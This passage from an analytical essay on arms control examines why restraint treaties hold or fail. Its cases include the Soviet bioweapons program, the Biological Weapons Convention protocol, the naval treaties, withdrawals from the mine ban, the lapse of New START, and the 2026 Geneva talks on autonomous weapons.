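The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and soon began a large expansion of its weapons program. Its leaders set up Biopreparat, an organization that officially made vaccines and drugs. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov had helped persuade them that the new science of genetic engineering could produce better weapons. At its peak the program employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, who ran a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, later said the plant could have made about 300 tons of anthrax after an order to mobilize. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas give the fullest account of the program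 in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012).

In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this believable. The American government suspected a weapons accident but could not prove it. In the 1990s, American and Russian researchers mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the site.

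People who had worked in the program revealed the rest of it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, described it after defecting to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. The Soviet Union had hidden most of the program for about fifteen years. If each round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier lasts a year, that is long enough to tempt even the more patient state to cheat.

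Some Soviet officials apparently thought the United States was cheating too. Inspections might have reassured them, so the lack of inspections may have encouraged the Soviet program as well as hiding it. The program also weakens the argument that states banned biological weapons because they were useless, since a superpower thought they were worth an enormous secret effort.

### The protocol of 2001

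In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would have added inspections. By 2001 the chair, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required countries to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept occasional random visits and allow an investigation if another member accused them of cheating.

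The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the measures would not catch a determined cheat but would endanger secrets about defense research and commercial products. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the protocol would have offered too little transparency and security.

A simple calculation supports the first complaint. If a country has 2,000 suitable laboratories and inspectors visit 40 at random each year, they have a 2 percent chance each year of reaching the one that is making weapons. Over ten years the chance rises to only 18 percent, and they would still have to recognize what they saw. Supporters of the protocol could answer that visits would force a cheat to work harder to hide, and that intelligence agencies could tell investigators where to look.

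The second complaint was partly about the government's own secrets. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small germ factory from commercial parts. The government called this defensive research, but a foreign inspector might have disagreed. Drug companies also worried about trade secrets. Some other governments were also an obstacle, because they wanted to weaken export controls in return for accepting inspections.

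Members have since returned to verification. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that the United States would lead work on an AI system for verifying compliance with the convention. A working group has been discussing compliance and verification as one of seven topics. After its August 2026 session, it had only five negotiating days left to finish its report to the 2027 review conference, according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Delegates had made progress on a body to review scientific developments but remained deeply divided over export controls. When the group met again in December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told it that the convention still had no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026)). The group works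 by consensus, so it is unlikely to agree on inspections in the time left.

### Mirror life

Scientists can sometimes act before governments do. Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but life uses mostly one form of each. Proteins, for example, consist almost entirely of "left-handed" building blocks. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Creating a mirror bacterium, made entirely of such molecules, would be a much larger step.

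In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should build a mirror bacterium. Immune systems recognize germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without triggering their usual defenses. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not attack it either. The group included researchers who had once hoped to create mirror cells. The scientists thought this was at least a decade away. They asked funders not to support it, but wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue.

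No laboratory is known to have built a mirror bacterium since, but this is weak evidence that restraint would survive military interest. Nobody could have built one in two years anyway, and no government is known to want one. Scientists also gave up little, because they can continue the work most likely to produce new drugs.

Genetic engineering is a discouraging precedent because scientists' caution did not restrain a government that expected a military advantage. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and the following year they agreed on safety rules at Asilomar in California. During the same years the Soviet Union secretly began using the new methods to develop weapons.

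Mirror bacteria may be different because they would be so hard to control. If they spread as the scientists fear, they would threaten the attacker's own people and crops, so a government that believed the warning would not want them even if a rival had them. This removes the temptation to defect that creates the prisoner's dilemma. The danger would come from a government that thought it could protect itself, or from a group that did not care.

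### How much dual use explains

Nuclear and biological technology both have civilian uses, so those uses alone cannot explain why only one of these bans has inspectors. The two cases also differ in other ways.

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| What a cheat needs | Kilograms of rare material from specialized plants | A small sample that can multiply in ordinary equipment |
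| What inspections could expose | Mostly nuclear secrets | Secrets of the drug industry and of defenses against disease |
| Whom the ban covers | All members except five nuclear powers | All members |
| How the superpowers valued the weapon around 1970 | Both considered it essential for themselves | The United States had given it up; the Soviet Union soon expanded its program |

The superpowers' interest in stopping the spread of the bomb clearly mattered, but it cannot fully explain why states accept inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention applies equally to the great powers and covers a vast civilian industry, yet its members accepted inspections. An army needs tons of gas, which is easier to find than a few vials of bacteria, so the physical difficulty of checking also seems to matter.

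The 1972 convention banning biological weapons was possible because the American government saw little value in them. It would hardly have accepted a ban it could not verify if it had considered them as important as nuclear missiles. The difficulty of checking compliance later helped to defeat the attempt to add inspections in 2001.

Checking was not the main obstacle to disarmament for the nuclear powers either. South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Inspectors later checked its production records and found no sign that it had hidden any nuclear material. Its government had decided it no longer needed the bombs, a decision that none of the five recognized nuclear powers has made.

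## Whether restraint lasts when threats and technology change

South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons as the Cold War ended and the dangers on its borders faded. Other states promised restraint in quiet years and later faced a more dangerous rival. If competition decides what states do, their agreements should weaken when a member feels threatened or when engineers produce a weapon the agreement does not cover. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, the bans on mines and cluster munitions, and the American and Russian nuclear treaties all faced this kind of pressure.

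### Battleships between the wars

When the Washington conference opened in November 1921, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes offered to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers, many of them unfinished. He asked Britain and Japan to scrap 36 between them. The treaty of 1922 allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of such ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and the five powers agreed not to start building any for ten years, with a few exceptions.

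The treaty gave nobody the right to inspect a shipyard, so governments relied on naval attachés, newspapers and spies. These were enough for counting battleships, because each took years to build, but a ship's weight was harder to determine. In 1936 an accident forced the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* into the British dockyard at Gibraltar, where the British discovered that it was well over its 10,000-ton limit. A cruiser somewhat heavier than declared could not have changed the balance of power much, though, so intelligence was good enough for the limits that mattered most.

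The competition shifted to cruisers. The treaty limited each one to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but not how many a navy could have, so the navies began building cruisers up to the maximum size. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to stop this. Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its shipping lanes, while the United States, which had fewer overseas bases, wanted large cruisers with a long range. In 1930 Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to limits of 15, 18 and 12 heavy cruisers respectively.

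Japanese designers then worked around the new rules. A cruiser now counted as light if its guns were no larger than 6.1 inches, so Japan gave the *Mogami* class fifteen guns of that size and designed the ships so that the navy could later replace them with 8-inch guns, which it did from 1939. The United States responded with light cruisers that also carried fifteen guns. The limits did not apply to ships under 600 tons, and Japan loaded so many weapons onto its small torpedo boats that one, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in 1934, killing 100 men.

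The competition view predicts all this, but the treaties still shifted the competition to much cheaper ships and kept the battleship race from resuming until the limits lapsed. Negotiators could also close loopholes while everyone still wanted a treaty. The 1922 rules did not count aircraft carriers under 10,000 tons, and Japan started building one to exploit this. The 1930 treaty closed the loophole before the ship was finished.

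The treaties collapsed because Japan left, a decision that competition explains less well. In 1921 Japan's chief delegate, the navy minister Katō Tomosaburō, accepted a smaller fleet because he knew the United States could outbuild Japan in any race. A ratio of ten to six was better than Japan could expect without a treaty. Many naval officers thought the ratio humiliating and militarily dangerous, and they fought the 1930 treaty bitterly. That November an ultranationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, whose government had accepted the 1930 treaty. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, and in December 1934 it gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty.

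The officers had some reason for alarm. In March 1934 Congress authorized enough ships to bring the United States Navy up to the treaty limits, after years of letting it fall below them. But leaving the treaty made Japan's position worse, because it freed the United States, which had far more shipyards and steel, from those limits. In 1940 a single act of Congress authorized 1,325,000 tons of new warships, which Japan could not match. The balance of industrial power favored the treaty in 1934 as it had in 1921, but the people making Japanese policy had changed. Vaynman's argument about political upheaval applies here in reverse, because a change at home closed off an agreement.

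### What the mine and cluster bans cover

The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans the production, use, storage and transfer of anti-personnel mines that their victims set off. Its members must also destroy their stockpiles, clear mined land and help survivors (Human Rights Watch, 2025). They may keep mines designed for vehicles and mines that a soldier detonates by remote control.

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions grew out of the mine ban, according to MAG, a charity that clears both weapons. Cluster munitions scatter bomblets, some of which fail to explode and can kill civilians years later, much as mines do. The convention bans producing, stockpiling, transferring and using these munitions, but exempts a few designs with fewer than ten bomblets that each seek out a single target.

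The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas never joined either convention. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025) counted 166 members of the mine ban and 31 countries that had not joined. Many of the non-members have a hostile neighbor and a long land border, where mines are most useful. The United States said it needed mines to defend South Korea.

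The ban seems to have influenced the American government anyway. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, reports that the United States made no new anti-personnel mines, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and spent more than any other country on clearing them. This began to change in late 2024, when President Biden agreed to send mines to Ukraine. In December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed geographic limits on American use and let commanders decide where to lay mines that deactivate themselves. He needed only a memo to do this, which shows how easily an informal commitment can be reversed.

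### Five countries leave the mine ban

| Country | Joined | Left | Reason its government gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | December 27, 2025 | Solidarity with its neighbors and flexibility for its forces, though it said at first that it had no plans to acquire mines |
| Latvia | 2005 | December 27, 2025 | Freedom for its forces to use any available means against an attack |
| Lithuania | 2003 | December 27, 2025 | A greater threat from Russia and Belarus, and the need to show that it would use every necessary measure |
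| Finland | 2012 | January 10, 2026 | Its defense needs after Russia's invasion of Ukraine |
| Poland | 2012 | February 20, 2026 | The same threat, and the need to fortify its eastern border |

Counter-IED Report quotes Finland as saying that it still supports the treaty's humanitarian aims. But Abramson reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to manufacture mines.

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland all joined the Mine Ban Treaty when Russia seemed less dangerous, so the threat clearly matters, but it does not explain the timing of their withdrawal very well. None of them left when Russia seized Crimea in 2014 or when it began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. By 2025, however, Russian minefields had helped to stop Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive, which made mines look more useful, and the new American government had made Europeans less sure of American protection.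 The countries also influenced each other. The Baltic states and Poland announced together in March 2025 that they favoured leaving, and Finland followed within weeks.

The treaty's rules may have hurried them. A member can leave on six months' notice, but if it is fighting a war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. This rule is meant to stop governments from abandoning the ban when they are most tempted to use mines. But it also means a country expecting an invasion has to leave while it is still at peace.

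Ukraine could not leave the treaty because it was already at war, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. In UNOG Newsroom's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025), a speaker called this a "fantasy suspension" because the treaty forbids mines "under any circumstances" and allows no exemptions. The other members agreed at their meeting that December that the treaty could not be suspended.

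They were gentler with the five members that were leaving. In their final report, they expressed "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. No other member has withdrawn. With Lebanon, the treaty now has 162 members, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

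In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Its government argued that a country preparing to defend itself should not announce which weapons it would refuse to use. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined the convention.

### The end of the nuclear limits

The American and Russian treaties broke down more slowly, and inspections stopped well before the limits did. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 provided for inspections only until 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Dan Coats, the American director of national intelligence, later said that Russia had tested the missile from a fixed launcher at ranges well over the 500-kilometer limit, then from a mobile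 launcher at shorter ranges. Neither test looked like a violation by itself.

Russia denied that the missile could fly so far and complained that American missile-defense launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. Officials in both countries also resented a treaty that bound only them while China built hundreds of missiles in the same range. The United States withdrew on August 2, 2019, and tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days later. Russia promised not to be the first to deploy such missiles, but it fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024 and dropped the promise in August 2025.

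New START also lost its inspections first. The two governments paused them in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He said Western experts had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases with drones, and that the Americans now wanted to inspect Russia's nuclear sites. His argument is an unusually direct example of the transparency–security trade-off, though he may also have hoped to pressure Ukraine's supporters.

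Russia still promised to respect the treaty's limits. In January 2025 the US State Department concluded that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during 2024. If that is right, the limits held almost completely for nearly six years without inspections, while relations between the two countries were at their worst since the Cold War. Each country could still use satellites to count the other's silos, submarines and bombers, but not the warheads on each missile. Both were also spending heavily to replace old weapons, which left less money for larger arsenals, so the treaty may not have constrained them much in those years.

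The United States and Russia have not replaced New START with anything binding since it expired in February 2026. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) discuss a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. In late September, after those six months had passed, the Kremlin's spokesman said negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

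The Shenzhen summit in November did not change much. Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Putin admitted afterward that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration (Reuters, in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The promised dialogue is not new either, since the same three countries, with Britain and France, have held formal talks on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results, according to the Arms Control Association.

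Its director, Daryl Kimball, wants all five countries to freeze their long-range forces and promise not to add warheads to the missiles they already have. The second promise would be important because adding warheads is much faster than building missiles. Each American land-based missile carries one warhead, but about half of them could carry three. The promise would be difficult to check without inspectors, since a missile with three warheads looks the same from above as one with a single warhead.

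### Three nuclear powers

During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow could largely ignore other arsenals when they negotiated arms limits. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* notes that China and the other nuclear powers usually stayed out of the treaties but kept their forces too small to upset the limits. China has since begun to catch up. The US Defense Department estimates that it had just over 200 warheads in 2020 and just over 600 in 2024, and that it will have more than 1,000 by 2030. The United States has about 3,700 in its military stockpile and Russia about 4,300.

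Two rivals can stop at equal numbers if each wants only to match the other, but three armed rivals cannot all be satisfied if each wants to match the other two combined. If their arsenals are *a*, *b* and *c*, the first state needs *a* ≥ *b* + *c* and the second needs *b* ≥ *a* + *c*. Adding these gives 0 ≥ 2*c*, which is possible only if the third state has no weapons. If the United States, Russia and China each started with 1,550 weapons, the United States would want 3,100 to match the other two. Russia would then want 4,650, and the United States would need 6,200 in reply.

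The race has no end in this model because of what each state wants, but states could want less. In 2023 Charles Glaser, James Acton and Steve Fetter argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the existing American arsenal could deter both rivals. A government that only wants to deter an attack needs enough warheads left after one to destroy what the attacker values. That number need not double because there are two possible attackers. In the same year a bipartisan commission appointed by Congress concluded that the United States would need a larger force, a different one, or both. It assumed that American weapons must be able to strike the enemy's own nuclear forces. On that assumption, every Chinese silo is another target. China has built about 320 silos in three new fields, and aiming two warheads at each would take about 640 warheads.

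A three-sided arms race depends as much on military plans as on the number of rivals. Those plans also worsen the security dilemma, since a force designed to destroy China's silos gives China a reason to build more of them. American missile defenses have a similar effect because they may leave a rival unsure that enough of its missiles would get through.

China has refused three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. On the morning of the summit, President Trump told Fox News that the Chinese say they would stop building weapons if the United States gave up 2,000 of its own, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). That would leave the American stockpile at about 1,700, still more than twice the size of China's. Trump called deep cuts "a hard thing to do".

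Xi Jinping's statement before the summit left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate. The omission may be a sign of flexibility, but it is weak evidence. China last held a formal arms control meeting with the United States in November 2023 and declined to hold another because it objected to American arms transfers to Taiwan.

The Quincy Institute proposes that the United States, Russia and China agree on equal limits for particular kinds of warheads and missiles. Equal limits at the present American level would let China keep building for years, while equal limits at the Chinese level would require cuts that neither Washington nor Moscow has shown any interest in making. The alternative is an unequal ratio, like the one in the 1922 naval treaty. The naval treaties show that a ratio can work among more than two powers, but also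 that the country with the smaller share may come to see it as an insult. China also has less reason to fear an open race than Japan did in 1922, because its economy is much closer in size to the American one.

### Can failed rules recover?

Some scholars think we shouldn't judge an agreement by whether it is holding at a particular moment. Sarah Percy and Wayne Sandholtz argue in *Why Norms Rarely Die* (2022) that states modify norms and sometimes replace them, but seldom lose them altogether. Others add that we should judge a rule both by whether it restrained the weapon and by what later lawmakers built on it.

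Bullets are an example of the law catching up with a weapon that an earlier ban had missed. In 1868 nineteen European states banned small exploding bullets in wars among themselves. The ban did not cover the expanding bullets that Britain developed in the 1890s, because they did not explode. But expanding bullets plainly violated its spirit, which gave other governments an argument against them, and in 1899 those governments banned them too.

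Rules to protect civilians from bombing took much longer to become treaty law. Governments never adopted the air warfare rules of 1923, but the League of Nations appealed to the same principles when it condemned the bombing of Chinese and Spanish cities in the 1930s. Bombing in the Second World War flagrantly violated the rules, yet a Tokyo court relied on them in 1963 when it found that the atomic bombings had been illegal. In 1977 governments adopted detailed protections for civilians against air attack in the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions.

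This is a fair correction to anyone who would have concluded in 1945 that the rules on bombing had failed for good. But 32 years passed between the end of the war and the protocol, and the rules did not save the hundreds of thousands of civilians who had already died. The argument is also hard to refute, because its defenders can always say that a failed rule needs more time. Later lawmakers may also have drawn more on the horror of the bombing than on the drafts of 1923.

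It also applies much better to bans than to limits on numbers. A ban expresses a judgment about a weapon, which people can repeat and extend after governments have broken it. A limit of 1,550 warheads does not imply that one more would be barbaric. When a numerical limit expires, the two sides keep some experience of negotiating and counting, but no stigma restrains them. The naval treaties left little behind except technical definitions, such as the method of measuring a ship's tonnage used in the Montreux Convention of 1936, which still governs the passage of warships through the Turkish straits.

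### Whom the mine ban still binds

A skeptic could say that the mine ban never restrained anyone who needed mines, and that the five withdrawals only revealed this. Much of the evidence fits this view. Most heavily armed states with hostile neighbors stayed out of the treaty from the beginning. The Landmine Monitor for 2026 reports new mine use by the governments of Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, of which only Ukraine is a member of the treaty.

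Norway also has a land border with Russia but has stayed in the treaty. In 2025 its foreign minister said he regretted Finland's decision and warned that weakening the commitment would make it easier for others to use mines again. Norway's border is only about 200 kilometers long, compared with Finland's 1,340, and lies far from its main cities, so mines would be less useful there. Norway also hosted the negotiations that produced the treaty, so leaving would embarrass it more. The lower value of mines and the greater stigma of leaving could both explain why it stayed.

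The same survey found armed groups laying mines in twelve countries, including Colombia, Mali and Nigeria. Ten of the twelve belong to the treaty. Their governments face a threat and could use their enemies' mines as an excuse to lay their own, but the survey reported no new use by any of them. A government fighting guerrillas has less use for a minefield than one facing tanks and infantry across a border, but armies have often mined the ground around their bases and power lines. The ban therefore seems to bind some governments at war, although not those that fear a large invading army.

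The five countries gave notice, waited six months and explained why they were leaving, although they could have bought mines in secret, much as the Soviet Union made biological weapons. They evidently thought that breaking the ban would be worse than leaving it.

The treaty has also had effects that last after a country leaves. Finland had relied on mines to defend its eastern border and joined only in 2012, after most of Europe. By the end of 2015 it had destroyed more than a million of them. Finland has since left the treaty and can legally use mines again, but it still has to replace the ones it destroyed.

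## Whether autonomous weapons can still be restricted

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. An anti-personnel mine works on a similar principle with much simpler sensors, exploding when someone steps on it. Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and armies have meanwhile begun to use early versions.

Nobody knows yet whether autonomous weapons will be restricted, so nobody can fit an explanation to the outcome. If competition determines it, armies will hand more decisions to machines once their enemies do, even if everyone dislikes the result. If military usefulness determines it, the countries that gain most from autonomy will block a ban. If the obstacle is verifying compliance, governments should object that they could not detect cheating. If stigma or fear of reprisal matters, a limit on weapons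 that target people could hold while other uses of autonomy spread.

### The same drone with different software

A small attack drone consists of motors, a battery, a camera, a radio and an explosive charge. In the piloted version, the camera sends video to a person, who steers by radio and decides what to hit. In the autonomous version, software on a small onboard computer searches the camera's images for shapes that match a tank, a truck or a soldier, picks one and steers toward it. Many piloted drones already carry a computer like this to hold a steady course or follow a moving vehicle. Their owner can make them autonomous by loading new software, without changing how they look from the outside.

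Inspectors could count the drones in a warehouse without learning how they would choose targets. They would learn more by reading the software, but they would also learn how to fool the drones, and the owner could replace the software after they left. This is why recent drones fall in Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone" of technologies that are both hard to distinguish and widely used. Even a witness to an attack could seldom tell whether a pilot had been steering the drone.

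### How jamming rewards autonomy

The radio link is the weak point of a piloted drone. A jammer drowns out the pilot's signal with noise on the same frequencies. Jamming works best in the last part of the flight, when the drone is far from its pilot, close to the enemy's jammer and often flying low behind trees or buildings. In Ukraine, both armies jam heavily along the whole front.

Engineers have responded with "last-mile" guidance. The pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works, and the drone flies the last few hundred meters by itself. Kateryna Bondar, of the American think tank CSIS, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that reached their targets from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. An increase from 15 to 75 percent would cut the number of drones needed per hit from nearly seven to about 1.3. The estimates are rough, but even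 a much smaller improvement would be worth the price of a cheap computer.

This resembles one of Alexander's traps, because each army's jammers give the other a reason to automate, whether or not either wants machines that choose their own targets. Both armies also get around jamming without autonomy by flying drones that unreel a fiber-optic cable behind them, often for 10 kilometers or more. Jammers can't cut that link, so the pilot stays in control until impact, but the cable adds weight and can snag.

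Armies also have their own reasons to keep a person involved. Russian and Ukrainian troops use many of the same vehicles, and a drone that picked its own targets near the front could easily attack its own side. Armies have less reason to require a human decision far behind enemy lines, where a drone is unlikely to meet friendly troops but may meet many civilians.

### What armies have fielded

| Weapon | What a person decides | What the machine decides | Evidence |
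|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx and similar guns that defend ships | When to switch on the automatic mode | Which incoming missiles or aircraft to shoot | Navies have used them openly since about 1980 |
| Harpy, an Israeli drone that attacks radars | Where to search | Which radar to dive into | The maker has sold it for decades |
| Drones with last-mile guidance | The target and when to attack | How to fly the final approach | Both sides use them in Ukraine |
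| Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, in Libya in 2020 | Unclear | Possibly the target | A UN panel's report of 2021 |
| V2U, a Russian drone | Where to search | Reportedly the target | Ukrainian military intelligence, 2025 |

Machines that select objects such as missiles and radars as targets are old, and few governments object to them. There is weaker evidence of machines that select people. A UN panel reported that Kargu-2 drones in Libya could attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that they had killed anyone in that mode. Ukrainian intelligence officers based their account of the Russian V2U drone on wreckage, which contained a commercial computer module with an American Nvidia chip. Ukraine has an interest in portraying Russian weapons as alarming, but the hardware would be capable of selecting targets.

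The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, goes further in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), calling these weapons "already a reality" and describing an arms race to develop them. The Reuters story in ThePrint more cautiously describes the weapons used in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza as "semi-autonomous". The difference depends partly on how autonomous weapons are defined, which was one of the few things the diplomats in Geneva had settled.

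### What the experts agreed

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that produced the ban on blinding lasers. In 2023 its members asked a group of government experts to draft "elements" of an agreement and left open whether it would be binding. According to a United Nations (2026) transcript, the group adopted its report by consensus on September 4, 2026.

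An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The final report excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out an attack chooses the specific target and the timing, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). On that reading, last-mile guidance does not count as autonomous, which makes an agreement easier to reach because armies could keep the kind of autonomy they now use most.

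The report asks states to keep these weapons under responsible human command and to limit the types of target, the area and the duration of an operation. Where feasible, people should be able to stop the weapon. States should also guard against "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. They cannot shift responsibility for an attack to a machine.

Much of this restates existing law. The ICRC pointed out that the experts had not agreed on any specific ban. It wants two bans, one on autonomous weapons that target people and another on weapons whose behavior users cannot predict. 日本時事新聞 reports that the second ban had wide support but was left out of the final text.

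### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The convention's 128 members met on November 16 for their Seventh Review Conference to decide what to do with this text. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the conference closed early on November 21 after a night of negotiation.

The United States argued in a November 4 working paper for a non-binding document, which states could put into practice at once and revise as technology changed. It also argued that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia likewise held that existing law already covers these weapons and raised procedural objections, according to the legal news site Jurist.

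Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the other side. In a November 13 paper, they asked for a binding protocol and wanted to settle the remaining disagreements while negotiating it, instead of discussing them all again first. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts 98 governments that supported such an agreement or were open to negotiating one.

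China's position is between the two. It has said for years that it favors a ban, but the ban it proposed in a 2022 working paper would have covered only weapons with several extreme features at once, including being impossible to stop after launch. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so China would lose almost nothing under that ban, as the usefulness view would predict.

| Proposal or decision | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
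|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| The seven states | A binding protocol | Draft for the members' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference paper | A binding protocol | Draft for the members' 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| What the conference adopted | A document of undecided legal status | Report to the members' 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

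The experts now have a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to write the document. They will explain how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, consider whether those laws need to go further, and recommend whether members should adopt the document as a binding protocol. The mandate does not contain the word "negotiate". Their first session begins on March 1, 2027.

Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted that members had not agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Both reactions are fair, because drafting an agreement goes further than listing its elements, but the experts must again work by consensus, so any country that opposed a binding protocol in 2026 can do so again in 2028.

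### How much the consensus rule explains

Any one of the 128 members can block a protocol, and talks can stop over procedure before they reach the substance. The members' annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to the campaign group Reaching Critical Will. The 2026 conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so its votes show how much support there is for negotiations, which the consensus rule hides. On October 29, 2026, its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the convention's members to start negotiating. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

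Supporters could get around the rule. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) points to an article of the convention that would let a majority of members, now 65, call a conference to negotiate a protocol. By August, 66 members had said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' text. Supporters could also write a separate treaty, as other governments did for mines and cluster munitions.

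Neither route would make an unwilling country join. The consensus rule can therefore explain why the talks in Geneva have produced no treaty, but not why the countries with powerful armies would stay outside one. The usefulness view explains that better, since the United States, Russia and Israel all have advanced arms industries and have recently fought wars with drones.

The difficulty of checking compliance appears to have played only a small part in American and Russian opposition to the proposed rules. The United States argued for flexibility and cited possible benefits for civilians, while Russia appealed to existing law. This is less surprising given that the rules mainly concern how armies use the weapons, and that the convention's ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors either. Verification could become a more serious obstacle if governments tried to ban possession.

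### Is existing law enough?

The laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians and attacks that would harm them out of proportion to the military gain. These rules apply to every weapon, so a drone strike on a crowded market is illegal whether a pilot or a computer picked the target. The United States and Russia think a new treaty would add little and might ban something useful. A machine does not panic or seek revenge, and it might one day distinguish combatants from civilians more reliably than a tired young soldier can.

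The ICRC replies that the person who launches an autonomous weapon may not know who or what it will strike, or when or where. Commanders have to weigh the harm to civilians before an attack, and they can hardly do so without knowing what the target is. After a wrongful killing, it may also be unclear whether to blame the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer.

This is a good argument for limiting the area and duration of an attack, since a commander can judge the risks of a one-hour search over an empty field. It is a weaker argument against all autonomous weapons. It also exposes a tension in the opposing case, because if existing law already demanded this much, a treaty that spelled it out would add very little burden for law-abiding armies. American officials can answer that a treaty might set rules based on today's understanding of a technology that changes every few months.

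A second objection is that a treaty would restrict only the countries willing to join and obey it. Japan's government took a similar position in 2024, when it asked for effective rules rather than legally binding ones and stressed that countries with advanced technology must take part. 日本時事新聞 reports that Russia and North Korea voted against the October resolution and China abstained. A protocol without these three neighbors would restrict Japan but not them.

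The objection is strongest for a country in Japan's position, but drafters could partly address it. A protocol could apply only between members, or lapse if an enemy used the banned weapon first, as the gas ban of 1925 did for many states. Members would probably stop complying after an enemy's violation even without such a clause. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. A conditional rule would be fairer to cautious states, but it would collapse at the first credible report of a breach, and reports about autonomous drones are hard to confirm.

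The case for acting soon is the same whether or not existing law has gaps. Lamberth and Scharre argue that states can more easily give up a weapon their forces do not yet rely on. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the experts, warned in March 2026 that governments could be "too late" if they waited. The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in August the UN secretary-general and the ICRC president said the world was close to letting machines target humans autonomously, which they called a "moral red line". They had asked in 2023 for a treaty by 2026.

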